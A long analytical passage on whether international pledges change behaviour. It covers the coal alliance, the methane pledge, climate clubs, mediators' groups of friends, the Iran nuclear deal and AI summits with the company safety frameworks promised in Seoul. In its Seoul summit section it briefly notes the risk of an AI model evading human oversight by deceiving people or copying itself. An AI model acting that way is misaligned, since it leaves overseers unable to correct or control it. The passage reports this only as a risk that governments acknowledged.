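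Individual cases give limited evidence of whether joining the Powering Past Coal Alliance changes a country's policy. When Morocco joined in 2023, coal supplied over 60 percent of its power and it had no phase-out date. Two years later it committed to phasing out coal by 2040, on condition that it receives enough international support, and experts whom Hoppe and Scheewel cite attribute the date directly to its membership. Membership did not speed up Germany's exit. A national commission had already proposed closing the country's coal plants by 2038 when Germany joined in 2019, and parliament wrote that date into law in 2020, although it is eight years later than the alliance allows. New Zealand and Norway, which are also members, do not mention phasing out coal in their latest national climate plans.

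The 2019 study identified five large coal users with more than a 5 percent chance of joining: Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia. Spain, Germany and the United States have since joined. South Korea, which was not on the list, joined in November 2025 with the world's seventh-largest coal fleet. Under the alliance's rules, it should close all 61 of its plants by 2030 because it is an OECD member. It plans to close 40 by 2040 and has not decided on the other 21, according to the Powering Past Coal Alliance (2025). Bahrain joined on the same day and counts equally as a new member, although it has never had a coal plant.

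South Korea's decision suggests that the alliance can sometimes attract countries for which keeping the pledge is expensive. There is little reason to expect the largest coal users to join soon. Bi, Bauer and Jewell (2023), in *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum*, put the chance of worldwide participation under current policies below 5 percent. They also warned that coal use could shift to other industries, because the pledge covers only electricity and lower demand from power stations makes coal cheaper for other buyers.

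### The methane pledge

Methane lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere but traps much more heat than carbon dioxide while it is there. The United States and the EU launched the Global Methane Pledge at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021. Signatories agree to take voluntary action towards a collective goal of cutting the world's human-caused methane emissions by at least 30 percent between 2020 and 2030.

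The goal is ambitious. Roelfsema and colleagues found in *Staying on track* (2026) that meeting it worldwide would cut methane faster than a typical pathway to 1.5°C. But no signatory has a national target under the pledge, so a government can sign, let its own emissions rise and still say it supports the goal. This probably helps explain why so many signed. The signatories are 159 governments and the European Commission, and they produce 61 percent of the world's methane, according to Hoppe and Scheewel in *Global Methane Pledge* (2026). China, India and Russia, three of the world's largest emitters, have not joined, as Insurance Journal reported in *World Is Off Course on Pledge to Slash Heat-Trapping Methane* (2025).

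The official assessment, the UN Environment Programme's *Global Methane Status Report 2025* (November 2025), estimates that human activity emitted 352 million tonnes of methane in 2020 and projects 369 million in 2030 under existing laws, a rise of 5 percent. If every country fully carried out its current plans, emissions would fall by 8 percent, far short of the pledged 30 percent.

The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) is even less encouraging. It finds that most signatories have yet to take concrete action and that their national climate plans imply a rise in methane emissions of about 15 percent by 2030. The two assessments differ partly because UNEP's covers the whole world and includes separate methane plans. The IEA figure also reflects many governments' practice of setting targets as reductions from a high forecast of future emissions. Both assessments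 can therefore be right, though they give very different impressions of how much governments have promised.

Hoppe and Scheewel found no evidence that signatories have done better than non-signatories since 2020. When Australia signed in 2022, its government stressed that the pledge was "aspirational" and "non-binding", and ruled out laws or taxes to reduce emissions from livestock, the country's largest source. The government expects Australian methane emissions to fall by 1.5 percent between 2020 and 2030.

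Governments' tendency to make promises that require little of them does not fully explain this failure, because many of the cuts would pay for themselves. Companies can sell the gas they stop leaking. UNEP calculates that measures providing more than 80 percent of the technically possible reduction would save about $8 billion a year overall. Yet companies have not adopted many of these measures. They may have more profitable uses for the money, and in many countries no regulator requires them to look for leaks.

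### Can a weak pledge become a stronger one?

Supporters of these pledges answer that early results are the wrong test, because joining a coalition gives officials access to experts and money and creates an expectation of action that governments later write into law. Their argument is the climate version of the argument that norms can deepen over time.

The evidence for expertise and finance is fairly good. Nearly 100 countries have completed or are developing national methane plans, 38 of them with help from the UNEP-linked Climate and Clean Air Coalition. Philanthropic donors promised another $480 million at the Antalya conference, taking the total since 2021 above $1 billion, according to Xinhua's *COP31 summit mobilizes over 480 mln USD to curb methane, super pollutants* (2026). This money is useful for writing regulations and measuring emissions, but UNEP estimates that making every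 technically possible cut would cost $127 billion a year by 2030.

Expectations have changed too. UNEP counted 127 countries with methane measures in their climate plans by June 2025, compared with 92 before 2020. All 141 updated plans that the IEA examined mentioned methane, but only around 20 set out specific measures for fossil fuel operations, and only five gave a number for the reduction.

Some signatories have since adopted binding rules. Nigeria introduced methane regulations for its oil and gas industry in 2023, two years after signing, and Hoppe and Scheewel judge that the pledge probably reinforced plans the country already had. Since May 2025 the EU has required fossil fuel importers to report how their suppliers control methane. But the EU had published a methane strategy a year before the pledge, so its law and its diplomacy may both have come from the same policy.

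There are also early signs of actual reductions. In November 2026 UNEP reported cuts by countries and oil and gas companies equal to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM* (2026). On the usual conversions, that is roughly 4 million tonnes of methane, a little over 1 percent of annual human methane emissions. UNEP's forecast of 2030 emissions is 14 million tonnes lower than its 2021 forecast. UNEP attributes that drop to new waste rules in Europe and North America and to slow growth in gas markets. The pledge could plausibly have contributed only to the waste rules.

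### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus doubts that voluntary pledges can ever be enough, for much the same reason that the coalition in Barrett's game stops at four members. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposes changing what a country gains by staying out. Each member of the club would set a minimum *carbon price*, the amount emitters pay per tonne of carbon dioxide. Members would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

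Unlike most punishments, a tariff can benefit the countries that impose it. When a large market taxes imports, foreign sellers often lower their prices to keep customers there. Members therefore have a reason to carry out the threat, as long as the tariff is small.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. In one example, the United States decides whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries, with a carbon price of $25 per tonne. The table shows the annual gain or loss to the United States in billions of dollars.

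| | Joins | Stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, a country that joins spends $11.9 billion on cutting emissions to avoid $10.7 billion of climate damage. A country that stays out spends almost nothing and still avoids $7.3 billion of damage because the others act. With a tariff, a non-member loses $15.6 billion in trade, while a member gains $36.7 billion by taxing the remaining non-members.

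Much of that advantage would disappear as the club grew, because there would be fewer outsiders to tax, but the threat of tariffs would still give countries a reason to join. If the United States were the only country outside, a 2 percent tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year, more than the $8.2 billion it would save by staying out.

Nordhaus ran the model with 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At $25 a tonne, a 3 percent tariff was enough to obtain all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 percent tariff obtained nearly all of them. At $100 the club mostly failed, because cutting emissions was so expensive that most countries preferred to pay the tariff. With few members, the tariff also covered little of world trade, so it put even less pressure on countries to join. Even this mechanism therefore supports only moderate promises.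 Nordhaus estimates that a price of $50 would cut emissions by 36 percent.

The most serious objection is that the model assumes outsiders do not retaliate. China responded to American tariffs with its own in 2018 and again in 2025, and a trade war could cost members more than they gain from the club. Nordhaus accepts that the tariff would conflict with existing trade law, and proposes amendments to allow it and prohibit retaliation. But the countries facing the tariff would have a say in those amendments. Members would also have to agree on a carbon price, which the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, considers even harder between countries than within one.

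Governments have tried parts of the idea. The G7 launched a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no tariff. The EU charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. In Nordhaus's model, charges of this kind do little to increase participation, because most emissions come from goods and electricity that countries never export. They may do more in practice, since Türkiye, a major exporter to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. But in Antalya, developing countries attacked the EU charge as a unilateral trade measure, and a tariff on all their exports would presumably anger them more.

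*Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes a version of the scheme meant to be easier to start. The United States and the EU would set a high carbon price, and other countries would avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of that price. In the model, this cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would on their own. The plan requires an American government that wants to lead.

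### When the United States left

Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020. Joe Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later. No other country left during the first American absence. Canada and the UK launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance in November 2017, five months after Trump announced the first withdrawal, and American states joined it on their own. South Korea joined after Trump ordered the second withdrawal.

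The United States did not formally leave either pledge. It joined the coal alliance in December 2023, as the Powering Past Coal Alliance announced in *The United States heads a group of countries making new commitments*, and the June 2026 assessment still lists it as a member. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has ordered ageing coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates.

The United States also remains in the methane pledge it helped create. But Congress has postponed a charge on methane leaks until 2034, and regulators have extended the deadlines for oil and gas companies to January 2027. Inside Climate News' *International Effort to Curb Emissions of a Climate Super Pollutant Falls Short* reported that American officials have also urged Europe to loosen its own methane rules. Canada now co-convenes the pledge, so the diplomatic work continues. American regulation is harder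 to replace, because the United States is the largest methane emitter among the signatories.

### Cost, survival, visibility and outsiders

Few members of these coalitions have clearly made sacrifices to keep their promises. The Netherlands agreed to close coal plants that were almost new, and South Korea may make a comparable sacrifice if it keeps to its plan. Germany's coal exit is expensive, with about €40 billion proposed for affected regions, but it came from a domestic bargain. Many coal alliance members had little or no coal to give up, and a country that signed the methane pledge can meet its obligation without reducing its own emissions.

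All three coalitions have survived changes of government, but the United States stopped complying with the coal and methane pledges after its government changed. National law has again proved more durable than a pledge. Germany brought coal plants back from reserve when Russia cut its gas supplies in 2022, but kept its legal deadline of 2038 for phasing out coal. The 1.5°C goal has lasted too, because removing it from the Paris Agreement would require a new agreement among the parties.

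Anyone can check whether a coal plant is still running, so a missed closing date is obvious. Methane leaks are also becoming easier to see. UNEP uses more than 35 satellite instruments to find large leaks and alerts the governments concerned, but only about 12 percent of its alerts received a reply in 2025. The methane pledge sets no targets for individual countries, so even a perfect measurement of a country's emissions would not show that it had broken the pledge.

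Countries outside these pledges have responded more to methane diplomacy than to the coal alliance. China published a methane plan in 2023 and co-hosted the Antalya summit on methane and similar gases without joining the methane pledge, but it has no plan to phase out coal. The strongest pressure on non-signatories comes from the EU's import rules, which affect exporters whether or not their governments have signed a pledge.

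## Friends and contact groups in peace processes and nuclear talks

The climate coalitions asked their members to change what they did at home, whereas groups of friends and contact groups mostly try to influence others, such as a government fighting a rebel army or a state that may be working towards a nuclear weapon. The outside governments also promise, though seldom in writing, to support one plan and not to help either side escape it. If they break that promise, the warring parties can usually break theirs without serious consequences.

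### What a group adds to mediation

Whitfield (2010), in *Working with Groups of Friends*, a handbook for mediators, counts four such groups in 1990 and more than thirty in 2009. They often help most by stopping outside powers from sponsoring rival talks, because a party that dislikes one mediator's proposal will look for another mediator with a better one. In Sudan's north–south civil war, talks under an East African regional body leaned towards self-determination for the south, while Egypt and Libya promoted a plan to keep the country united. Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States formed an informal troika that kept other mediators away and strengthened the East African talks, which produced a peace agreement in 2005.

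A group can also give a mediator leverage. A UN envoy has no army and little money, but the members may be able to offer aid, threaten to withhold it, or call a president who trusts them. UN officials included Japan in the group for East Timor because its presence would reassure Indonesia. Once the parties sign a settlement, members can pay to carry it out, send peacekeepers, and complain when someone breaks the terms.

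Whitfield identifies five things that affect whether a group helps: the region, the warring parties, and the group's membership, leadership and timing. Regional powers can undermine a group from the start. In 1997 the UN brought together Afghanistan's six neighbours, Russia and the United States to discuss stopping the flow of weapons, but some of these states were arming the Afghan factions. Lakhdar Brahimi, the UN envoy, resigned in 1999, citing "bitter disappointment". In Tajikistan, by contrast, the regional powers wanted the war to end, and the two sides reached an agreement in 1997 with support from an informal group of friends.

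A rebel movement that wants international recognition is easier to influence than one that lives off smuggling or will accept nothing short of secession. Most successful groups have had four to six members, who put a settlement above their other interests and supported a single mediator. Groups have rarely played much part in the most violent phase of a war.

Their record probably makes these groups look more effective than they are. Major powers seldom leave a conflict they care about deeply to a group that supports someone else's mediation, so groups of friends tend to form around conflicts in which the powers have only a moderate interest. Joining also requires very little of a state. Whitfield notes that a state can gain almost as much from appearing to help as from helping, which is why so many ask to join.

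### Namibia

South Africa took Namibia from Germany in the First World War and governed it under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. The South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO) began an armed struggle the same year. In January 1976 the Security Council demanded free elections under UN supervision, but South Africa did not accept the demand.

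The United States and the Council's four other Western members looked for a way to hold those elections as the Contact Group, which started work in April 1977, according to *Ad hoc multilateral diplomacy* (2009). The five countries had influence in South Africa partly because American vetoes protected it from UN economic sanctions. They had much less influence over SWAPO, so they also worked through Angola, Botswana, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zambia, the African states that supported it.

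In February 1978 the group held "proximity talks" in New York, in which mediators carry proposals between delegations that do not meet. The resulting plan split control of the elections: a South African administrator would run them, but a UN representative had to approve every step. South Africa would cut its troops to 1,500 within 12 weeks of a ceasefire and confine them to two bases. The plan put off the question of Walvis Bay, an important port that South Africa claimed, because including it might have made the talks fail. Both sides had accepted the plan by the end of July, and on 29 September the Security Council adopted it in Resolution 435. According to the United Nations' history of the operation, the Contact Group had expected independence by the end of 1978.

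Independence took more than eleven years. South Africa would not allow an election that SWAPO was likely to win, and a meeting in Geneva in January 1981 failed to set a date for a ceasefire. The Reagan administration then tied Namibia's independence to the withdrawal of Cuban troops from neighbouring Angola. The group got the parties to accept constitutional principles in 1982, but it collapsed the following year, and the American diplomat Chester Crocker continued alone.

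In *The United States and Namibian Independence, c. 1975-1989*, Saunders attributes the breakthrough to luck as much as diplomacy. By early 1988 the war in southern Angola had reached a stalemate, unrest inside South Africa had changed its government's calculations, and the Soviet Union was working with the United States to end regional wars. In December 1988, Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed an agreement that linked Cuban withdrawal to Resolution 435.

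The UN began carrying out the plan on 1 April 1989, and it nearly failed at once. SWAPO fighters crossed from Angola, and South African forces killed about 300 of them in just over a week. Saunders partly blames SWAPO's exclusion from the 1988 talks. Melber and Saunders (2007), in *Conflict mediation in decolonisation*, similarly stress how important it was that all the parties "owned" the process. A joint commission of Angola, Cuba and South Africa, with American and Soviet observers, met within days and restored the ceasefire. The UN mission grew to almost 8,000 people by the November elections, which SWAPO won with 57 percent of the vote. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, and South Africa handed over Walvis Bay four years later.

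The Contact Group wrote a plan good enough to use a decade later, but it could not make South Africa carry it out. Critics say the Western powers were content to let the talks drag on. Saunders thinks they were sincere and that only full-scale sanctions, which were never likely, could have forced South Africa out sooner. That defence is only partly convincing. Sanctions were unlikely mainly because members of the group opposed them, so the group had more leverage than it was willing to use.

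### El Salvador

El Salvador's civil war killed about 75,000 people between 1980 and 1992. In December 1989 Álvaro de Soto, who later became the UN mediator, quietly met leaders of the FMLN, the guerrilla movement, in Montreal because they could not get American visas. The rebels were considering UN mediation but feared that the United States, which was arming the Salvadoran government, would pressure the mediator through the Security Council.

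De Soto took his approach from UN committees, where the chair sometimes breaks a deadlock by gathering a few "friends of the chairman" to work out a deal away from the full meeting. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Alvaro de Soto* (1996), he recalled choosing Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela because he could count on them to put aside any interest in the outcome. Nordic countries with influence among the guerrillas helped privately. De Soto dealt separately with Cuba, the Soviet Union and the United States, which had all taken sides.

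For more than a year, de Soto did not let the four Friends meet as a group. He briefed each government separately and told it what would help. Venezuela's president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, would summon guerrilla leaders to Caracas and scold El Salvador's president by telephone, using talking points de Soto had prepared. Mexico hosted most of the negotiations. De Soto described the arrangement as a quintet with "a very authoritarian conductor", though one with little power to enforce anything.

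By mid-1991 the talks had stalled over a ceasefire. Under the agreed framework, the two sides would stop fighting and then continue negotiating, with no assurance of a result. According to the Secretary-General's report to the United Nations, the FMLN therefore wanted to keep its military strength during the ceasefire, and the government refused. In July the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, met both sides and the leaders of the four Friends at a summit in Guadalajara. In September the parties agreed to settle all the political questions before the ceasefire, so that neither side had to disarm without a political agreement.

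The government and the FMLN guerrillas reached a deal minutes before midnight on 31 December 1991, as Pérez de Cuéllar's term ended. The Friends had spent the last days lobbying negotiators outside the formal sessions. Mexico pressed the guerrillas hardest, and the United States, which had been sceptical of the talks, pressed the government. The agreement halved the army, created a new civilian police force and turned the FMLN into a political party. The United States then joined the four Friends in supervising its implementation. In December 1992 the five governments marked the end of the first phase with a joint statement, transmitted in the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1992* (1992).

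In May 1993 an explosion in Nicaragua exposed a large weapons cache that part of the FMLN had hidden in violation of the agreement. The government could have abandoned the deal over this, but the FMLN disclosed its other caches, the UN supervised their destruction, and the 1994 elections went ahead. The war did not resume, and in 2009 the former guerrillas' party won the presidency and took office peacefully.

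The Friends worked in favorable conditions. A guerrilla offensive in November 1989 had shown that neither side could win, the Cold War was ending, and the US Congress cut military aid to the government in 1990. But other wars ended badly in the same years, and the Friends gave both sides a reason to believe the mediator would not simply follow Washington.

### The Friends of Syria

In early 2012 France, with American support, convened the Group of Friends of the Syrian People to show support for the opposition to President Bashar al-Assad. Assad's government called the members "enemies of Syria". In December 2012, 114 states, more than half the UN's membership, attended the group's meeting in Marrakesh. The war continued until rebels drove Assad out in December 2024.

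The group had no neutral mediator to support and no plan that both sides could accept. Whitfield concludes that the outside powers never united behind a peace effort. Russia and Iran, which were keeping Assad in power, were not members. Several members were arming or funding different opposition factions, and in 2013 Brahimi, by then the UN's envoy for Syria, advised the group to focus on reducing divisions within the opposition. The group shrank to a core of eleven governments.

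Membership was only part of the problem, though. A group needs to include the powers that can wreck a settlement, and those powers must also prefer a settlement to winning. From 2015 the separate International Syria Support Group included Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia as well as the Western powers. It helped arrange a truce in February 2016 that reduced the fighting for some weeks, but its members still disagreed about whether Assad should go, and Russia continued bombing.

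Libya had a more mixed result. Germany and the UN held six preparatory meetings before a conference in Berlin in January 2020, where the outside powers involved in the war promised not to interfere in it. Some broke that promise almost immediately by sending more weapons. The pledge was mostly a signal, but the conference also set up working groups and helped start talks among Libyans that produced a lasting ceasefire.

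### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran insists that its nuclear programme is peaceful, but the gas centrifuges that *enrich* uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons.

Whitfield notes that the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union negotiated with Iran between 2013 and 2015 to limit its nuclear programme. The resulting Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, of 14 July 2015, was not a treaty, and nobody signed it. The US State Department told Congress that it consisted of "political commitments". Yet it ran to more than 150 pages and was more precise than many treaties.

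Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 for ten years. In return, the other parties would lift most of their nuclear-related sanctions once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, and the sanctions relief began in January 2016.

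The International Atomic Energy Agency had continuous access to Iran's declared enrichment sites and could track uranium from the mine onwards. It could also ask to visit undeclared sites. If Iran objected, a commission of the parties would decide, and the whole dispute could take no more than 24 days. Iran, China and Russia together could not block access, because granting it required only five of the commission's eight votes.

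The negotiators also kept the Security Council veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia could not use its usual veto to protect Iran. This procedure became known as *snapback*, and Resolution 2231 gave it the legal force that the deal itself lacked.

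The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, then shipped the excess abroad. Critics also objected that the most important limits would expire, that the deal did not cover missiles, and that Iran had lied about its past weapons research. Supporters replied that a limited deal was better than no limits, and that inspectors would give warning if Iran tried to build a bomb later.

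The Iran nuclear deal was vulnerable in Washington because it lacked Republican support. No Republican in Congress voted for it, and it survived in 2015 only because Senate Democrats blocked a vote to reject it. Months before the negotiators finished, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". On 8 May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had not found Iran in breach of its main limits.

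The other parties stayed in but could not deliver what Iran had been promised. European companies left Iran because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. Britain, France and Germany set up a trading company to avoid US sanctions, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year, then exceeded them in July 2019. It ended the inspectors' extra access in February 2021, and by April it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is technically close to weapons grade. In 2022 it removed many of the inspectors' cameras.

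The Biden administration tried to revive the deal, but Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and Biden could not give one. In June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, and UN sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China, which had helped negotiate the snapback procedure, refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

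The deal's verification worked very well, showing first that Iran was complying and later how far it had exceeded the limits. But verification could not deter Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, left it openly and lost little support among his own voters. Once Iran stopped receiving the deal's benefits, it retaliated by reducing inspectors' access, so monitoring got worse just as the danger grew.

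The Iran nuclear deal had 42 supporters in the Senate, and a treaty would have needed 67 votes, so the realistic alternative to the deal was probably no agreement at all. Even a treaty might not have lasted, because presidents can leave treaties too, as George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The negotiators could perhaps have made the deal more durable by winning some Republican support at the outset, but that would have meant stricter terms, which Iran might have refused.

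### The coalition of the willing for Ukraine

Britain and France began assembling a coalition of the willing in March 2025 to protect Ukraine after a ceasefire with Russia. In September 2025 Emmanuel Macron announced that 26 countries had committed to join a "reassurance force" on land, at sea or in the air, though Poland and Italy ruled out sending troops to Ukraine. In January 2026 Britain, France and Ukraine signed a declaration of intent to deploy forces and set up military hubs in Ukraine after a peace deal. By then the coalition had created a headquarters near Paris and drawn up plans, and Britain had set aside £200 million to prepare its troops. The coalition had not deployed the force, because every government had made deployment conditional on a ceasefire and Russia said it would treat foreign troops as legitimate targets. Russia, a holdout, could therefore delay deployment by continuing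 to fight. The planning takes money and staff, so it is more than a signal, but it does not show that governments would accept casualties.

### Why some of these promises lasted

The parties to these conflicts gave up far more than the outside governments did. South Africa left a territory it had ruled for 75 years, the FMLN handed over its weapons, and Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. Group members mostly contributed money for UN missions and their diplomats' time. The United States made a larger policy change in El Salvador, pressuring a government it had armed for a decade. Members of the Friends of Syria imposed sanctions and sent aid, but few gave up an aim of their own to make a settlement possible.

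All five Contact Group members changed governments between the adoption of Resolution 435 and Namibia's independence, and the plan survived. The Iran deal did not survive the first change of party in the White House. One reason is that the settlements in Namibia and El Salvador required difficult steps over a short period that were then hard to undo, since nobody can easily reverse a country's independence or reassemble a disbanded guerrilla army. The Iran deal required the American president to renew sanctions waivers every few months, which gave a president who opposed the deal regular chances to end it. Most promises about frontier AI, as well as the US–China channel on AI incidents, also require continuing restraint or cooperation.

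Breaches were easiest to detect where an independent body had people on the ground. UN staff monitored the elections and the troops in Namibia, and nuclear inspectors measured Iran's uranium. The outside governments' own promises were much harder to check, because the groups had no inspectors to monitor their members, and states that send weapons to a war after promising to stay out usually do so secretly.

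Some influential outsiders eventually supported these efforts. The Soviet Union and Cuba, which were not in the Contact Group, helped carry out its plan, and the United States supported a Salvadoran process that it had first viewed with suspicion. But after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, banks and companies in countries that still supported the deal obeyed American sanctions because they needed the American market more than Iran's.

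## What the AI summits promised and what was kept

Governments have agreed to nothing at the AI summits comparable to the limits in the Iran nuclear deal, which inspectors could measure. They have mostly asked companies to write and follow their own safety rules, so the best evidence on whether the summits worked is what the companies did next.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies to address them, and meet again in 2024. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities, in whatever way was "context-appropriate".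 A government could keep all these promises by sending officials to meetings and funding some research.

The summit led to some of the promised research, including an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Four major developers also agreed at Bletchley to let government testers examine new models before release. Three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access in late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

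Governments came closest to a firm commitment on frontier risk in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, the 27 countries and the EU that signed the ministerial statement recognised that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) noted that the signatories also agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk. But the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no common thresholds.

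France called its event the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and public access. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 61 signatories to the Paris declaration, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. It would have been hard to write a text that satisfied both governments.

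The United States and Britain both endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026, but the subject had changed. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), the full text, covers skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and wider access to AI. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The headline of Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also included a $200 billion boost.

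| | Endorsers | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Severe risks and thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | No | Yes | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Access and development |

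The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones that both the United States and China endorsed, and neither text required them to change a policy. The summits had no secretariat to keep an unfinished promise on the agenda, so each host could choose a new subject. India's choice of subject suited most of the new signatories, which have no frontier developer and more reason to fear being left without AI.

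### Access and military AI

China was already organising governments around access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, and that December China launched a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building at the UN, with Zambia as co-chair. The group mainly holds meetings and training, and joining requires almost nothing of a government. It could still matter for frontier AI, because its members may expect access to the technology in return for accepting limits on it.

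Governments have discussed military AI mostly in separate meetings. The United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use in February 2023, and more than 50 countries later endorsed it. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the subject the same month. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China did.

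Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and regularly scores AI companies. The reversals did not breach the military declarations, which call for governments to use AI responsibly but not for companies to refuse military work.

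### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

The easiest promise to check was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a *safety framework*, a policy for evaluating and managing severe risks from its models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), signatories had to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable and describe what they would do if a model reached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

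The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. Soon afterwards, an independent tracker found that six of the original sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, lists published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Soon after the deadline, the list included frameworks from 12 companies. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The six signatories with no framework were 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The total was still 12 when METR updated its analysis in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu (now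 Z.ai) still had not published a framework, more than two years after signing.

Still, the deadline seems to have influenced many of the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so their signatures added little. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit. They might have done so eventually anyway, but the timing is hard to explain without the pledge. This is probably the clearest direct effect of any of the four summits.

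The frameworks vary a great deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the 12, although thresholds were central to the Seoul promise. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. Only eight described conditions for halting a model's development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a score for each company on each criterion, along with the passage that supported it. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

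These scores look very low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already shown they can do. A company that combined the best practices found across the 12 companies would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

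More seriously, outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had broken its framework. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which would let the whole industry lower its standards without anyone breaking a promise.

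### The retreat from promises to pause

A company that stops developing a dangerous model bears the whole loss, and a rival may release something similar a few weeks later. This prisoner's dilemma makes deep agreements hard to sustain, and the companies responded much as the theory predicts. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some made a pause depend on what their competitors do.

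Anthropic, for example, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, five of them since February 2026. The first of those five, version 3.0, weakened the company's commitment to pause. Revising a safety policy is often sensible, because a company learns more about the risks as it tests more capable models. But Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell an improvement from a retreat without a record of the changes and the reasons for them.

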